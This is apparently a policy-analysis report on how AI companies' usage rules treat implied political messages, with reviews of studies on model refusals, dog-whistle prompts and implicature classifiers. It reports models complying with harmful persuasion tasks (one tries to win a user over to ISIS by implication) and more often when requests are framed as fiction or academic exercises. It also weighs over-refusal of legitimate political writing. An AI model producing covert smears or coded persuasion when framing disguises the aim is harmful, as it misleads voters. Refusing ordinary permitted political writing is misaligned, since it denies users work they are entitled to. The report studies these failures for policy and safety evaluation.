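| Anthropic, 2023 | Banned for businesses only | Banned for businesses only | Banned for businesses only |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Probably banned | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Banned if misleading | Banned if misleading, if matched to voters' profiles, or if automated and not disclosed as such | Allowed, unless matched to voters' profiles |
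| Anthropic, 2026 | Banned if misleading | Banned if misleading, or if automated and not disclosed as such | Allowed |
| Google, 2024 | Banned if it is a misleading claim about a governmental process, made to deceive | Same as for one post | Probably allowed |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the three to mention implied advocacy. The word "implied" only helps to identify which messages are campaign messages, and whether OpenAI forbids one depends on what the user does with it. OpenAI prohibits creating campaign content at scale, automating outreach, deciding which voter should get which message, and running campaign chatbots for the public. It prohibits segmented messages even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. It allows help with brainstorming slogans and with speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. A candidate could therefore get help with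 a slogan like "Funny how that works" and repeat it at rallies.

OpenAI's focus on scale and distribution resembles the 2002 American law, which also relied on features other than the ad's meaning. That law applied a threshold of 50,000 people, whereas OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", and its examples of prohibited uses include posts and comments without a minimum number. It advises campaigns to ask whether they are generating a workflow that creates or adapts scaled content or automates distribution. A volunteer who wants one post probably isn't doing that, and neither is someone who wants one script for the Yellowtail ad, although a television station would show the ad to a whole state.

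Wisconsin Right to Life's successful defence would be little use under OpenAI's policy. A group that said its bulk messages were about filibusters and not about Feingold would still have to explain why they weren't lobbying, which OpenAI also prohibits. The same policy bans defamation and using the company's services to deceive people, at any scale. If Vale did nothing wrong, a single post about the contracts could break both bans, since courts in many places accept that a true statement can defame someone by what it implies.

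Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI did not let people build applications for campaigning and lobbying because it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. It now says the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Neither reason depends much on whether a message is true, and under both, an accurate message sent to a million people is a bigger concern than a misleading one in a single speech.

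#### Anthropic

Anthropic has replaced its ban on political advocacy with a ban on deception. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses, but not individuals, from using its products for "political advocacy or lobbying" and for targeted campaigns to influence elections. In June 2024, Anthropic extended the restriction to everyone and prohibited promoting or advocating for "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position".

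That wording was not limited to direct appeals. Read literally, it would have stopped a student from getting help with a speech in favour of a bicycle lane. But it mentioned only advocacy *for* a candidate, and the contracts message is against one. A reviewer would have had to treat opposition to Vale as a "position", or as implied support for whoever was running against Vale. Both readings are natural enough, but OpenAI's phrase "for or against" avoids the problem.

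Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the blanket approach had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 the company allowed ordinary advocacy and restricted only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. One clause barred lobbying and advocacy materials that contained "demonstrably false claims about facts, data, or events". The contracts message would not have broken that clause, because its only factual claim is true, but it could have broken a neighbouring clause on misleading political information.

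The policy in force since November 2026 no longer bans "personalized vote or campaign targeting", as Rijo notes. It also drops the clause on demonstrably false claims. It still bans misleading information about candidates, and a separate section prohibits misleading information about any person. Anthropic also combined its rules on fake accounts and hidden sponsors into a new section, which applies to commercial as well as political deception.

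For veiled ads, the policy's ban on concealed sponsorship may matter more than any of its rules about what the ads mean. One group in the *McConnell* evidence called itself Citizens for Better Medicare and got its money from the pharmaceutical industry. Under the current policy, Anthropic could object to such a group hiding its funding without first deciding what its ads implied. That objection would not apply if the industry ran the ads under its own name.

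#### Google

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has only one clause about politics, which prohibits facilitating "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" if the purpose is to deceive. The clause doesn't mention candidates, so it seems to have been meant for falsehoods about things like voting and vote counting. But it could also cover the contracts message, which suggests that someone corrupted the awarding of city contracts, a governmental process.

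Google's requirement of a purpose to deceive is a bigger obstacle. A volunteer who sincerely believes that Vale is corrupt isn't trying to deceive, even if the belief is false. Anthropic's ban on misleading information has no such requirement and could apply to an honest mistake. Google's wording is more lenient toward sincere users, but a reviewer would need evidence of what the user believed, and a request for "a wry post about these contracts" contains none.

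Google also prohibits "the insulting of others". Applied literally, that would cover the Yellowtail ad and a large share of campaign speeches. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Political criticism could qualify under the public benefit exception, but the policy doesn't mention it.

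### How far the policies depend on explicit claims

These policies cover more than explicit falsehoods. OpenAI's policy names implied advocacy, and Anthropic and Google both use "misleading", the ordinary word for true statements that produce false beliefs. Anthropic's policy no longer includes the clause on demonstrable falsehoods, which was the one that depended most clearly on explicit claims.

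Some rules can apply even if a text makes no political claim. Anthropic prohibits content designed to discourage legitimate political participation "through deception or intimidation", and OpenAI prohibits what it calls demobilization. Suppose a leaflet reads, "Police will be on Mill Street all day Tuesday. Got any unpaid fines?" Tuesday is election day, and Mill Street has a polling station. The police really will be there, so the leaflet contains no false statement, but its author obviously wants some people to stay at home. A rule against intimidation covers this leaflet as easily as it covers an open threat.

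The policies do depend on explicit claims to a lesser extent. "False or misleading information" and "misleading claims" both suggest a statement, written or implied, that a reviewer can check. The accusation against Vale fits well enough. The Horton ad doesn't, if Saul is right that it worked by making viewers' racial attitudes count for more and conveyed no particular claim. Anthropic and Google would have to deal with it under their rules on hateful content, but the ad never mentioned race. Anthropic also bans "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" that distort behaviour by impairing decisions, but that clause concerns products and services that use them, and applying it to one ad with a photograph would be a stretch.

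The examples in the policies are also mostly things a reviewer can recognise without working out what is implied, such as fabricated endorsements, fake voter letters and undisclosed synthetic media. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, which summarised the company's election rules in April 2026, listed misleading information about voting processes but not about candidates. The omission may indicate which violations the company had most in mind, but it doesn't narrow the rule.

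The largest gap is that none of the policies explains how to decide what a message implies. The contracts message is safe under the Roberts test because one reasonable reading is innocent, but it is deceptive under the FTC's approach if one reasonable reading is false and a significant minority of readers adopt it. The word "misleading" is compatible with either test, so two reviewers at the same company could apply the same policy to the same post and reach opposite results.

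### The choice between narrow and broad wording

The strongest reason for narrow wording, and the one behind *Buckley*, is that people should be able to tell in advance whether a rule applies to them. Anyone can check a draft for "vote against", but it is much harder to predict whether a reviewer will find a remark about a councillor's brother misleading. The uncertainty is worse when a company may act on suspicion, because cautious users will also avoid permitted subjects that might look suspicious.

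Narrow wording also makes it easier to treat political opponents alike. When reviewers and models have to decide how damaging a hint is, they may judge hints against politicians they favor more harshly. The 2002 law avoided this by looking at an ad's audience and broadcast date, which don't depend on whom the ad attacks. OpenAI's scale test, which applies to all users and not only to official campaigns, has some of the same advantage, and would have more if the policy defined "scaled" with a number.

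Rules that reach implied advocacy also put legitimate speech at risk. People often raise suspicions about officials by hinting, because they don't have proof. A resident who notices the brother's contracts can't know whether Vale steered them, and it may take public suspicion to get anyone to investigate. Anthropic's experience with its 2024 rule suggests that broad bans do affect users who are doing nothing objectionable. A ban on all political advocacy also hurts a first-time candidate with a chatbot more than an incumbent with a paid speechwriter.

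The first argument for broad wording is that narrow wording failed. The magic-words test caught only around 10% of candidates' own ads. It also favours professionals, because Bailey and his colleagues knew how to lead viewers to a conclusion without using a magic word, while an angry resident who writes "Defeat Vale" gets caught. A rule against explicit accusations would have the same bias. A language model would also make evasion easy for everyone, since it can turn "Vale takes bribes" into a dozen deniable versions in seconds.

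Defenders of broad wording can also argue that a refusal does little harm when users can write the two sentences themselves. A refusal does more harm to a campaign that relies on AI for most of its writing, especially if the main AI companies adopt similar rules.

Broadly worded rules can also lead companies to drop political content altogether. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU in 2025 because of the new regulation. Google had complained that its definition of political ads was so broad that identifying them reliably at scale would be difficult. The regulation mainly requires transparency, so neither company had to stop, but both preferred carrying no political ads to sorting them. An AI company with a vague rule and a cautious legal department could likewise train its models to avoid local politics, and the resident would lose help with a fair question about tenders.

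Broad wording is easier to defend if the company also explains how it will interpret messages. For example, it could publish this rule: "We treat a message as making an accusation if most of its intended readers would take it that way. We also consider what you asked the model to do. If a fair reading is innocent and your request gives us no reason to doubt it, we will not restrict your account." Under this rule, the company could decline the volunteer's request to hint that Vale takes bribes, because the request makes the post's purpose clear. It would help the resident who asks for a post calling on the city to publish its tenders. It might refuse the user who supplies true facts and asks only for a wry tone, if most readers would see an accusation, but it would not restrict their account.

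## Whether models refuse requests for implied or coded messages

Refusals should work much better when a user states the aim, for example by asking the model to hint that Vale is corrupt without saying so. If the user only pastes in the facts about the contracts and asks for a wry tone, the model has no more evidence of that aim than a reader would.

Users who know this can leave their aim out of the request. Experienced campaigners know which facts to pick and what tone to ask for, so refusing explicit requests for implied messages mostly stops amateurs.

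Many requests fall somewhere in between. The user may reveal the aim only after the model has written the post. A user can also ask for a timeline of the contracts in one conversation and a sarcastic closing line in another. Or the model may add the hint itself. If a user asks for "something punchy" about the contracts, the model could easily add "Funny how that works" because posts like this often end that way. The user didn't request an insinuation in that case, so the company would have to change how the model writes rather than what it refuses.

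### When the user states the aim

A stated aim helps only if the model acts on it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *It's the Thought that Counts* by instructing models to persuade a user of a given statement. A second model played the user, who initially disagreed, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence.

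Every model argued for the harmless statements. On 100 statements urging acts such as murder and human trafficking, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always refused. Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o did so for 59 of the 100. But GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same 100 acts.

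The two versions also differed in where the harmful request came from. In the persuasion version, it was in the model's standing instructions and the user's message objected to it, whereas in the other version the user made the request. GPT-4o may have been less likely to refuse a harmful request in its instructions than one from a user. That would still matter for political messages, because a business that builds a campaign app on a model writes the standing instructions.

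In one conversation that Kowal and colleagues reproduce, Gemini tries to win the user over to the terrorist group ISIS largely by implication. It asks what means would be justified if every peaceful path were blocked, and reports what ISIS "would argue" about the harm it causes. A model told to persuade may thus use implication without being asked to.

These figures show that a model can comply with a request even when its aim is plainly harmful. They don't show how often a current model would agree to smear a councillor, because the models tested are out of date and most political persuasion is legitimate. The method would also be less reliable for hints. The judging model agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample of messages, but Kowal and colleagues suspect that people label highly implicit attempts at persuasion inconsistently.

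### Requests that contain dog whistles

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, studied requests that mostly leave the aim unstated. Their test, DOGBENCH, uses 50 templates with a gap for a word or phrase. The templates ask for writing such as speeches, editorials, jokes and short stories, and some ask the model to support or oppose whatever fills the gap. The researchers filled the gap with 223 dog whistles from an existing glossary to make 11,150 prompts, and with explicit slurs and insults to make 5,900 more for comparison.

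The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight models with openly available weights, including versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each reply was harmful.

| Type of prompt | Harmful replies, dog whistles | Harmful replies, explicit terms |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 16.70% | 3.83% |
| Supports the term | 21.25% | 4.12% |
| Neutral | 15.29% | 3.88% |
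| Opposes the term | 13.50% | 3.41% |
| Humour | 21.54% | 9.62% |
| Role play | 17.80% | 2.37% |
| Story | 14.72% | 1.95% |
| Opinion | 11.75% | 0.90% |

All ten models gave harmful replies more often to dog whistles than to explicit terms. Rates for dog whistles ranged from 11.76% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 24.59% for Mixtral-8x7B. Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 3.1's rate was 16.78% with 8 billion parameters and 19.75% with 70 billion. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 had rates of 15.09% and 15.99%, a difference that could easily be chance.

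Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training has concentrated on openly abusive language and misses dog whistles. They suggest that larger models may be better at recognizing the hidden meaning, and so more likely to write text that fits it. If so, better understanding would make models more dangerous unless companies also trained them on coded language.

### How much of the fourfold gap comes from the scoring

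The judge applied different standards to the two sets of prompts. For dog whistles, it received the term's hidden meaning and could label a reply a refusal, harmless, implicitly harmful or explicitly harmful. Both kinds of harm counted as failures. For explicit terms, it received no hidden meaning and had only one category for harm.

Liu and colleagues give a full breakdown for the smaller Llama model. It refused 24.01% of the dog-whistle prompts and gave harmless replies to 59.21%. Another 16.45% of its replies were implicitly harmful, and 0.33% were explicitly harmful. On the prompts with explicit terms, 5.80% of its replies were harmful. The dog whistles therefore drew harmful replies about three times as often if both kinds of harm count, but far less often if only explicit harm counts. Counting only explicit harm isn't fair either, because the single harm category for explicit terms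 also covers replies that justify or normalise harmful attitudes. Measuring the gap would require judging both sets by the same standard.

The choice of terms is a bigger problem. The list includes slang rarely used outside extremist forums, but also "school choice", "property rights" and "cut taxes". Some people use these phrases as codes, but a model that receives one without context and writes a favourable editorial is doing what newspaper columnists regularly do. The judge was told to mark such a text as implicitly harmful if it promoted policies that signalled exclusion when read with the hidden meaning in mind. An insult gives a model no policy to defend, which could explain part of the gap without any failure of safety training.

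The effect of supportive framing is also hard to interpret, because some terms on the list are slogans and others stand for a group of people. Supporting a racist slogan is harmful, but a speech in praise of "bankers", which antisemites use to mean Jews, is hardly antisemitic, while an attack on them might be. The averages mix both kinds of term, so asking a model to endorse a coded slogan could have a considerably larger effect than the rise from 13.50% to 21.25%.

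The published rates also seem to come from far fewer than 223 terms. Only one of the opinion templates is neutral, so its harm rate for each model should be a whole number out of 223. The rates are instead 0%, 2.78% and 5.56%, or zero, one and two out of 36. The percentages for other templates fit the same pattern, with about 35 explicit terms. If only 36 dog whistles were used, each model answered roughly 1,800 dog-whistle prompts. Chance would still be unlikely to explain a 13-point gap, but with so few terms, it matters a great deal whether most were policy phrases or extremist slang. Liu and colleagues report results by model and type of template, not by term.

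Human checkers agreed with the judge, Claude, on 92.6% of 500 replies. This suggests that Claude applied the scoring rules much as people would, but it doesn't show that the rules were right. The rules could be tested by adding ordinary phrases such as "bicycle lanes", giving the judge an invented hidden meaning for each, and measuring the share of favourable editorials it marked as harmful. If that share were near 15%, DOGBENCH would mostly be measuring the judge's instructions.

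Some of the gap is probably real, since models that write approvingly about almost anything would likely do the same with obscure slang. But companies have since replaced the models tested, and the fourfold figure is not a good estimate of how much more often models fail on coded language.

### What Anthropic's election tests cover

Anthropic's April 2026 tests are closer to political practice, because their 600 single prompts reflect how people talk to Claude about elections. Two Claude models handled the prompts almost perfectly. But in describing the tests, Anthropic doesn't say how many of them asked for implied content.

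Opus 4.7's perfect score means that it declined every request Anthropic had classed as harmful, but those requests may not have included any for insinuation. Someone also had to sort each prompt into the harmful or legitimate half beforehand, which favours clear cases.

Anthropic has since added 12 election scenarios to its tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing report released with the model in July. In each scenario, a simulated user gradually escalates. The scenarios include psychological targeting of voters and packaging fabricated claims to go viral. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times, and Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations and failed in about 11.

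The card describes one success that resembles catching an implied message. A simulated user asked for tweets reacting to a debate, written in the voices of several fictional people. Opus 5 declined because the tweets could serve as templates for fake grassroots support. Each tweet might have been harmless, so the model had to infer what they were for, but it could do so from the request for several invented voices rather than from anything hidden in the wording.

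Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, adds 16 scenarios about influence operations. Some involve manipulation that looks like ordinary work, such as editing copy or sorting posts, and partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure. These scenarios better match the case of a user who asks for a smear in pieces. In one conversation, the model again helped with wording but not with conduct. It helped with the messages for a social media campaign but would not create the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look independent.

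Both cards also report weaknesses that matter for implied messages. Opus 5 was more willing to produce questionable content when a user presented it as a mock-up or fiction. Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, so the volunteer may get the post before explaining that it should make voters think Vale takes bribes.

The consequences of a wrong decision grow as models become more capable. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on two simulated campaigns, one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and one to inflame social divisions. That version scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The released model refused both tasks, but Anthropic calls them clear violations of its policy, so the refusals are little evidence of how the model handles unclear requests.

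### The cost of refusing

A model that refused every request for an implied message would also refuse many people with good reasons for asking, which companies call over-refusal. In Anthropic's election tests, Mythos 5.1 refused none of the 300 legitimate prompts. That result is statistically compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 1%, and the rate could be higher for borderline requests if the test contains few of them. On a separate set of 2,700 political prompts, which Anthropic uses to compare how the model treats opposing views, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% when it ran without Anthropic's standing instructions, compared with 5.1% for the previous model.

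A general reluctance to imply things would make a model nearly useless to speechwriters, because campaign speeches are full of implied content.

Satire is difficult because it often states the view it attacks and leaves the criticism implied. Averaged across the ten models in DOGBENCH, the judge rated about 20% of replies to requests for humour *against* a dog whistle as harmful, compared with 9% of replies to requests for opinion pieces against one. Some of those jokes were presumably hostile to the group that the term stands for. In others, the judge may have taken a satirist's imitation of a bigot at face value. A model that became more cautious about humour would stop both the hostile jokes and the satire.

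Teachers and researchers may need the same implied messages that a propagandist wants. *How to Build an Election Rumor* (DiResta, 2026), published in October, presents a game that lets readers write their own election rumour and see how such stories are constructed. A teacher who asks a chatbot for five posts that imply fraud without alleging it states that aim as openly as a campaign would. Saying that the posts are for a class may not prove their purpose, because anyone can say so. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic exercise.

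Explaining coded language seems much safer than producing it. The neutral opinion template in DOGBENCH is a question about what a dog-whistle term implies, and six of the ten models gave no harmful replies to it. The test also depended on Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling such material, because it had to read each reply to a dog-whistle prompt alongside the term's hidden meaning.

When a user asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, it helped with the scene but would not write out the call, because the script would work just as well in real life. By the same reasoning, a model would refuse to write a fictional leaflet that insinuates something about an invented councillor, since anyone could swap in a real name. But hints are far more common than fake polling information in political fiction, and a two-sentence hint saves a real campaign very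 little work, so the model should probably write the leaflet.

Whether refusing a request does more good than harm depends on how many of the people who make it mean harm. Suppose 100 users ask for a wry post about the brother's contracts, and five want to mislead voters. Using the earlier values of 2 for the benefit of declining each violation and 1 for the harm of refusing each innocent user, declining all 100 requests would bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 95. If 100 users ask for a deniable hint and 60 want to mislead voters, declining would bring a benefit of 120 and a harm of 40. The proportions are invented, but they show why a company could reasonably refuse requests that state the aim of deniability and allow those that don't, even though the resulting posts may be identical.

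Instead of refusing, a model could offer the volunteer a post that gives the facts about the contracts and openly asks the city to publish its tenders. Most people with an honest concern should be content with that, or at least be willing to explain what is wrong with it. If the volunteer replies that the post must leave voters thinking Vale is corrupt without ever saying so, they have made it explicit that they want an implied accusation.

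## Whether classifiers recover implicature in political speech

A classifier checking the volunteer's finished post, whether written by a model or by hand, may have only the post's two sentences as input. What it can infer from them depends largely on how it works.

### Four kinds of classifier

The simplest kind of classifier is a word list, which flags any text containing words such as "bribe", "corrupt" or "kickback", regardless of context. It would catch "Councillor Vale takes bribes" but miss the contracts message. Adding "funny how that works" to the list would catch that message, but it would also flag harmless complaints that it rains every weekend, and it would still miss the version that ends "What a coincidence".

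Training adjusts a small network until its scores match the labels people have given to a set of texts. After several thousand campaign messages, the network might learn that a relative, a contract and a sarcastic last line often appear together in messages that people label as accusations. It could then give the contracts message a high score, even if the message were reworded. It can score a message without any other information, but the score is reliable only if the training examples resemble that message. It also can't explain what the message implies about Vale, so a reviewer won't know whether the sarcasm or just the word "contracts" raised the score.

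A developer can also ask a language model a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this message make a misleading claim about a candidate?" The model needs no labelled examples, because its training has already covered nepotism and sarcasm, and it can use any context the developer adds, such as the volunteer's request. But its one-word answer is hard to interpret, because "no" could mean either that the model missed the hint or that it detected the hint and classified it as fair comment.

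Finally, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can receive the text of the policy along with the message. OpenAI designed its gpt-oss-safeguard models for this use. The developer can tell such a model to write the spelled-out message first and only then apply the rule. For the contracts message, its steps might look like this:

1. The author calls the brother's contracts odd without giving a reason.
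2. The likely accusation is "Vale used a council seat to get the brother three contracts". A milder reading is "Somebody should check how the city awards contracts".
3. The policy forbids misleading information about candidates. The accusation would be misleading if Vale had no part in the tenders, but the message doesn't show whether that is so.
4. This is a possible violation, and a reviewer should look at the tender records.

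A reviewer can see where this reasoning goes wrong, and a developer can change the rule by editing the policy instead of relabelling thousands of messages. But this kind of classifier needs the most context. It needs information about the election and preferably the user's request, and the policy has to explain how to handle a message with two readings. It is also slow and expensive, so a company would probably use a cheaper classifier to choose which messages it sees. If the cheaper one caught only 24% of implied accusations, the whole system could catch at most 24%.

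### Explaining what a politician implied

In tests from 2020, some language models missed even simple presuppositions, such as the one in "John stopped smoking" that John used to smoke. More recent tests use real political speech, which is harder. A 2025 study by Paci and colleagues used 31,822 passages from the Italian corpus, 14,932 with an implicature and 16,890 with a presupposition. Each came with the four preceding sentences and a linguist's explanation of the implied content.

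In one experiment, four small models each had to pick the linguist's explanation of a passage from four options. The wrong options were explanations of other passages, usually on the same topic.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% |
| Choosing the option that shares most wording with the sentence | 64% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% |
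| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% |
| Guessing | 25% |

A program that only compared wording did better than three of the four models. GPT-4o-mini beat it by six points, which Paci and colleagues take as a sign of some real ability to interpret implied content. They may be right, but the lead is small, and the model's accuracy fell to 65% on questions where all the options shared a clear topic.

A reviewer learns more from whether a model can explain the implied content without a list of options. Linguists graded 150 explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each of three prompts. With a plain request, 21% were fully correct, and including four worked examples made no difference. With a prompt that explained implicature and presupposition and asked the model to proceed step by step, 27% were fully correct.

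This gain is about nine answers out of 150, which could be chance, and came entirely from presuppositions. Fully correct explanations rose from 17% to 29% for presuppositions but went from 25% to 24% for implicatures. The Llama and Qwen models that Paci and colleagues trained on the corpus in 2026 were also much better at explaining presuppositions than implicatures. Even with step-by-step prompts or training, models seem to do best with content that the wording itself signals.

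The grades are debatable. In one passage, the speaker implied that the prime minister was wrong to play down low turnout in Emilia-Romagna. GPT-4o-mini wrote that the prime minister's dismissal was superficial, and a linguist marked the answer totally wrong. Another answer counted as totally correct although it blamed "politicians" for Italy's damaged image and the original explanation blamed the left-wing government. A company should worry more about the second answer because it left out who was being accused, and "someone at city hall favoured the brother" is a much weaker accusation than "Vale favoured the brother".

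About two-thirds of the step-by-step answers were at least partly correct or included the right explanation among several. That may be enough for a rule against implied advocacy, but not for one against misleading claims. Nobody asked people to write their own explanations, so the study has no human score for comparison. Even two linguists' explanations might not have matched every time.

### Detecting that something is implied

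A competition on the same corpus produced much higher scores. In the IMPOLS task at EVALITA 2026, an Italian evaluation campaign for language software, teams received 2,637 excerpts, each with one marked segment. The segment contained questionable implied content in 1,332 of them. Systems had to detect this content, classify it as an implicature or a presupposition, and then identify the type of implicature. Gregori and colleagues, who organised the task, scored the systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

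| System | Detects implied content | Implicature or presupposition | Type of implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenji-Endo | 0.95 | 0.22 | Did not enter |
| RES2 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Prompt without training | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The published figures imply that Kenji-Endo made about 41 errors on the 813 test excerpts. It missed about 26 of the 420 excerpts with questionable content and wrongly flagged about 15 of the other 393, so its recall was about 94% and its false positive rate about 4%.

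The score of 0.95 and the 27% rate of correct explanations are compatible because the studies tested different tasks. In the detection task, a system that answered "yes" to "Funny how that works" would get full credit even if it misidentified what the message accused Vale of. To write out the implied message correctly, it would also have to identify the accusation.

The organisers also made detection easier by marking the segment to judge. Spezia, Ferrara and colleagues (2026), in *RES2 at IMPOLS 2026*, admit that this limits their system's practical use, because in real traffic another program would first have to find the segment. About half of the excerpts were positive, which would make almost any detector look more precise than it would be if violations were rare. The teams could train on 1,824 labelled excerpts, whereas GPT-4o-mini had at most four examples.

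The 0.46 score is weak evidence that language models can't detect implied content. It comes from a single small, old model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to classify segments by whether they contained "an implicit meaning that is not bona fide true", a linguists' term for questionable content that the prompt didn't define. Random guessing would have scored about 0.50, so the prompt probably didn't convey the task to the model. A stronger model with a definition and a few examples might do far better.

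RES2's 0.64 for naming the type of implicature doesn't measure how well it recovered the implied message either. A reviewer needs to know what the message accuses Vale of, not whether a linguist would call the accusation particularized or generalized. The task was also hard partly because there were only 456 training examples. Spezia and colleagues had Google's Gemini write two more versions of each, changing the surrounding text but keeping the words that carried the implicature. This raised the score from 0.41 to 0.64. As expected, the system did best on conventional implicatures, which a particular word carries.

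The detection errors are more surprising. Presuppositions accounted for nine of the 11 segments with implied content that both systems missed, even though they have triggers. Many of RES2's misses involved definite descriptions, such as phrases beginning with "the". Most of these are innocent, as in "the city council", so the trigger doesn't distinguish them from phrases that presuppose something questionable, such as "the Vale family's contracts racket".

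### Whether the winner relied on surface cues

In *Kenji-Endo*, Scozzaro, Rinaldi and colleagues describe a model of the same name with about 130 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it from scratch on books, news, forums, subtitles and Wikipedia, keeping the documents with the most common words, and then trained it further on the detection task. For distinguishing implicatures from presuppositions, they prompted it without further training, and it gave the same answer for every excerpt. The model probably learned what passages with questionable content tend to look like, rather than how to work out what Italian politicians were hinting at.

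The organisers' examples show how that could happen. In the segment they label as having no questionable content, President Giorgio Napolitano thanks Italians for their trust and affection. In the one they label as having such content, he says the parties on his side represent the clearest break with the old system of power, implying that they are better than their predecessors. A program could separate these two by distinguishing thanks from party politics. This pair may not be typical, but if many of the segments without questionable content were ceremonial, a high score would be much less impressive.

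There is better evidence that a classifier can score well on these data by recognising who is speaking. Spezia and colleagues trained a classifier on sound alone, using 345 features such as pitch and voice quality. It scored 0.74 at detecting implied content when the same politicians appeared in the training and test data. When every politician in the test data was new to it, the score fell to 0.53, close to chance. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise voices, which helped because some politicians' speech in the data evidently contained implied content more often than others'.

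A text model could do the same with a politician's favourite phrases and subjects. Neither team reported testing its text model on politicians absent from its training data. RES2's detection score fell from 0.98 on held-out parts of the training data to 0.91 on the official test. Spezia and colleagues see no overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere), but the drop means roughly four times as many errors. Kenji-Endo's score barely changed, but 29% of its errors were on excerpts from one politician, Pierluigi Bersani, so its accuracy may also depend on who is speaking.

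Several tests could show whether a detector relies on surface cues:

- Train it on some politicians and test it on others.
- Give it only the length and position of the marked segment. A high score would mean that the way people chose the segments gives away the answer.
- Keep the words and change the situation. The contracts message should score high in a rival's leaflet and low in a newsletter for builders.
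- Add a sentence that cancels the implicature, such as "The tenders were open and Vale had no part in them". The score should fall.
- Hide the message and ask about the implied claim anyway. A model that still answers "yes" is relying on what it already believed.

A company could run all of these tests on its own classifier fairly cheaply. The test with new politicians is the most urgent for elections, because every campaign brings candidates who were not in the training data.

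### How newer models do on tests like these

Researchers have recently run versions of the last three tests on larger models, though with everyday conversation instead of political speech. For *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) collected 300 everyday questions and used GPT-4o to write several contexts for each, so that the words stayed the same while the situation changed. When a timid house guest asks a host beside an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest wants the window closed. In another context, the same question could be an offer to turn on the heater. Models had to choose the implied meaning from five options, most of which would fit the question in some other situation.

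On 400 hard items, people chose correctly 88% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. The way Arai and Ren selected items exaggerates this gap. They kept an item only if at least four out of five people agreed on the answer, which almost guarantees a high human score, and they chose many of the hard items because models tended to disagree with people about them. The errors are more informative than the gap, since models often read too much into a remark. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A classifier with the same habit would read a reporter's plain sentence about the brother's contracts as malicious.

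Telling the models to explain their reasoning before answering changed little. o3 stayed at 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 65% to 62%, and the smaller GPT-5-mini rose from 56% to 62%. Some of these models already reason before answering, so the instruction may have added nothing. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) proposes a more specific prompt, which summarizes Grice's maxims and instructs the model to look for a mismatch between the literal words and what a cooperative speaker would say. As the title indicates, this helped. A developer could put a similar summary in a reasoning classifier's policy.

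In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on hidden messages and on remarks that cancel or weaken an implicature. They collected 271 implicatures and gave each such a follow-up remark. In one example, a person asks whether they can help and is told that a friend "was looking for someone to buy drinks". The speaker then adds that the friend must have found somebody by now.

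On short dialogues written by researchers, GPT-5.4 with reasoning recognised 81% of the implicatures, compared with 91% for people. On real telephone conversations, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%, compared with 78% for people, and every other model shown in the main comparison did worse than chance. The scoring somewhat favoured people, though. A group of raters counted as recognising an implicature if they rated it as more likely than their own average item, whereas models had to prefer "true" to "false". Half of the items the raters saw included a cancelling remark, which lowered their average.

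On the telephone conversations, the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, became less confident in the implicature after a remark cancelling it in 84% of cases, compared with 92% for people. But it both recognised the implicature and responded to its cancellation in only 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did both in 32%. Its score may be low partly because the researchers estimated its confidence from ten true-or-false answers, which would miss a small change in confidence if all ten answers were the same before and after the remark.

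Two large open models correctly judged every implicature based on "some" even when the sentence that implied it was hidden. They already rated it likely, for example, that not all places charge a certain tax, so their answers don't show whether they could interpret the sentence. Prior assumptions could also affect the Vale example. A model that rates councillors as generally likely to favour their relatives may detect an accusation in any mention of the brother, and a model biased against a particular party may detect more accusations against that party's opponents, or fewer. Asking the model how likely it is that Vale steered the contracts, with and without the message, would show how much of its answer comes from the words.

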